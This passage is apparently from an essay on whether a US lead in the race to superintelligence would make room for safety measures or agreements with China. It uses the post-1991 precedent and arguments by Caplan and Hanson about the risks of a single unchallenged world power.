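People who want the United States to win first and relax later can make a reasonable case. As Aschenbrenner argued, a leader can spend part of its lead on safety. A large lead might also make a bargain easier, because Fearon's problem of private information shrinks when everyone can see who is stronger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. A wider gap might persuade Beijing to settle. If some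 country must be able to dominate, one with elections and independent courts is more likely to give up emergency powers than one without them.

But a bigger lead also makes the commitment problem worse, because the stronger the United States became, the less China would trust its promise not to exploit that strength. Efforts to widen the lead may also stiffen China's resistance. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators took the American offer of AI talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing, and they generally agree that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

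American officials believe their country has a lead. Bessent said it was "obviously" ahead and concluded that "we must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A lead creates room for safeguards only if someone is willing to give up part of it, and an official who wants to extend every lead will never do that. But Trump's more favourable comments about regulation came when he thought the United States was leading "by a lot", which gives some support to the idea that a lead could make room for safeguards.

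The nearest precedent for a winner is the United States after 1991, which restored some of what it had given up during the Cold War. President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the short-range nuclear weapons stationed abroad, Congress halted nuclear testing in 1992, and in 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most secrets automatically once they were 25 years old. But the security institutions built for the Cold War remained. Senator Moynihan's bills to abolish the CIA failed, and surveillance grew again after 2001.

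That winner still had to deal with other nuclear powers. A country that won the race to superintelligence outright might not. Its government would no longer be restrained by foreign criticism, which embarrassed American officials and helped turn them against segregation, or by comparison with other countries. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a totalitarian world state would have no outside world to show that a better life was possible. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even make them safer. Caplan was writing about tyranny, but a democratic winner would lose the same comparison, and its citizens would have nowhere to go if it stopped being democratic. Robin Hanson adds that any world government might decay simply because it had no competitors.

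Some futurists hope that people with good values will compete hard for as long as they must, then act on those values once they are safe. That requires them to still hold those values at the end. A government in a long race promotes the officials who move fastest, and after twenty years those officials would decide whether to slow down.

Assadi suggests that encouraging agreements between states may be more promising than encouraging a world government. Agreements are weaker and easier to break, but if one turns out badly, other governments still exist and can leave it.
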